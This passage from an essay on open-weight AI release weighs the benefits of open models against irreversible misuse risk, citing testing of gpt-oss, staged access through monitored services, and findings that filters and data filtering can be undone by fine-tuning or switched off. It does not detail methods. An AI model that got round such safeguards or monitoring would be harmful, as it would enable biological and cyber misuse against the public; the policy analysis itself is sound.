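The 2025 verdict on gpt-oss therefore doesn't carry over to a newer open model. The newer model may start with abilities that gpt-oss lacked even after fine-tuning, and being no better than other open models is less reassuring now that they are more capable. Even for gpt-oss, the verdict on its absolute capability is probably less secure, because better scaffolds and stronger models to learn from can increase what an adversary gets out of it. But gpt-oss probably also adds less to what adversaries could do without it, because stronger open models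 have been released.

### Weighing openness against caution

Tests of dangerous capabilities don't measure the benefits of open weights. Casper and colleagues list innovation, flexible use, wider access to AI and independent safety research, such as the work DeepSeek R1 made possible on a model near the frontier. OpenAI's model card says open models could be useful for health care where privacy and cost limit the use of closed services, and gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of medical conversations. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, expertise in training AI could become concentrated in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it.

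Defenders, too, can use open models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It isn't clear which side gains more. Thinking Machines notes that attackers could use the same skills against large numbers of unpatched systems.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting access has already lost its purpose because open models are now extremely useful for a range of offensive cyber tasks. That is a good reason for organisations to strengthen their defences immediately, but a weaker reason to release a much more capable model, since the results for Kimi K3 show that the best closed models could still do considerably more.

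The main argument for caution is that a release can't be undone. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." A developer that waits can still release the model later, after defenders have prepared or better tests have become available. According to The Decoder, AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the strongest systems to prepare. But while a developer waits, researchers and legitimate users go without the model.

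A developer that still controls a model can correct weaknesses found in testing. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused one category of dangerous biology requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. If the early version's weights had been public, anyone could have kept using them.

Developers have sometimes justified open release by saying that they filtered the training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering was effective and selective in protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

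Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. For example, a developer might first offer the model through a monitored service, then allow fine-tuning on its own computers, with early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Widening access gradually lets the developer discover misuse while it can still respond, and collect better evidence about what people can make the model do. But customers of a monitored service can't do everything that an adversary with the weights could, so the developer would still need to test adversarial fine-tuning before releasing the weights, even if it found no misuse in the earlier stages.

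Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They suggested developing models that resist harmful fine-tuning and investing in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. Those societal defences would also help against models that are already public.
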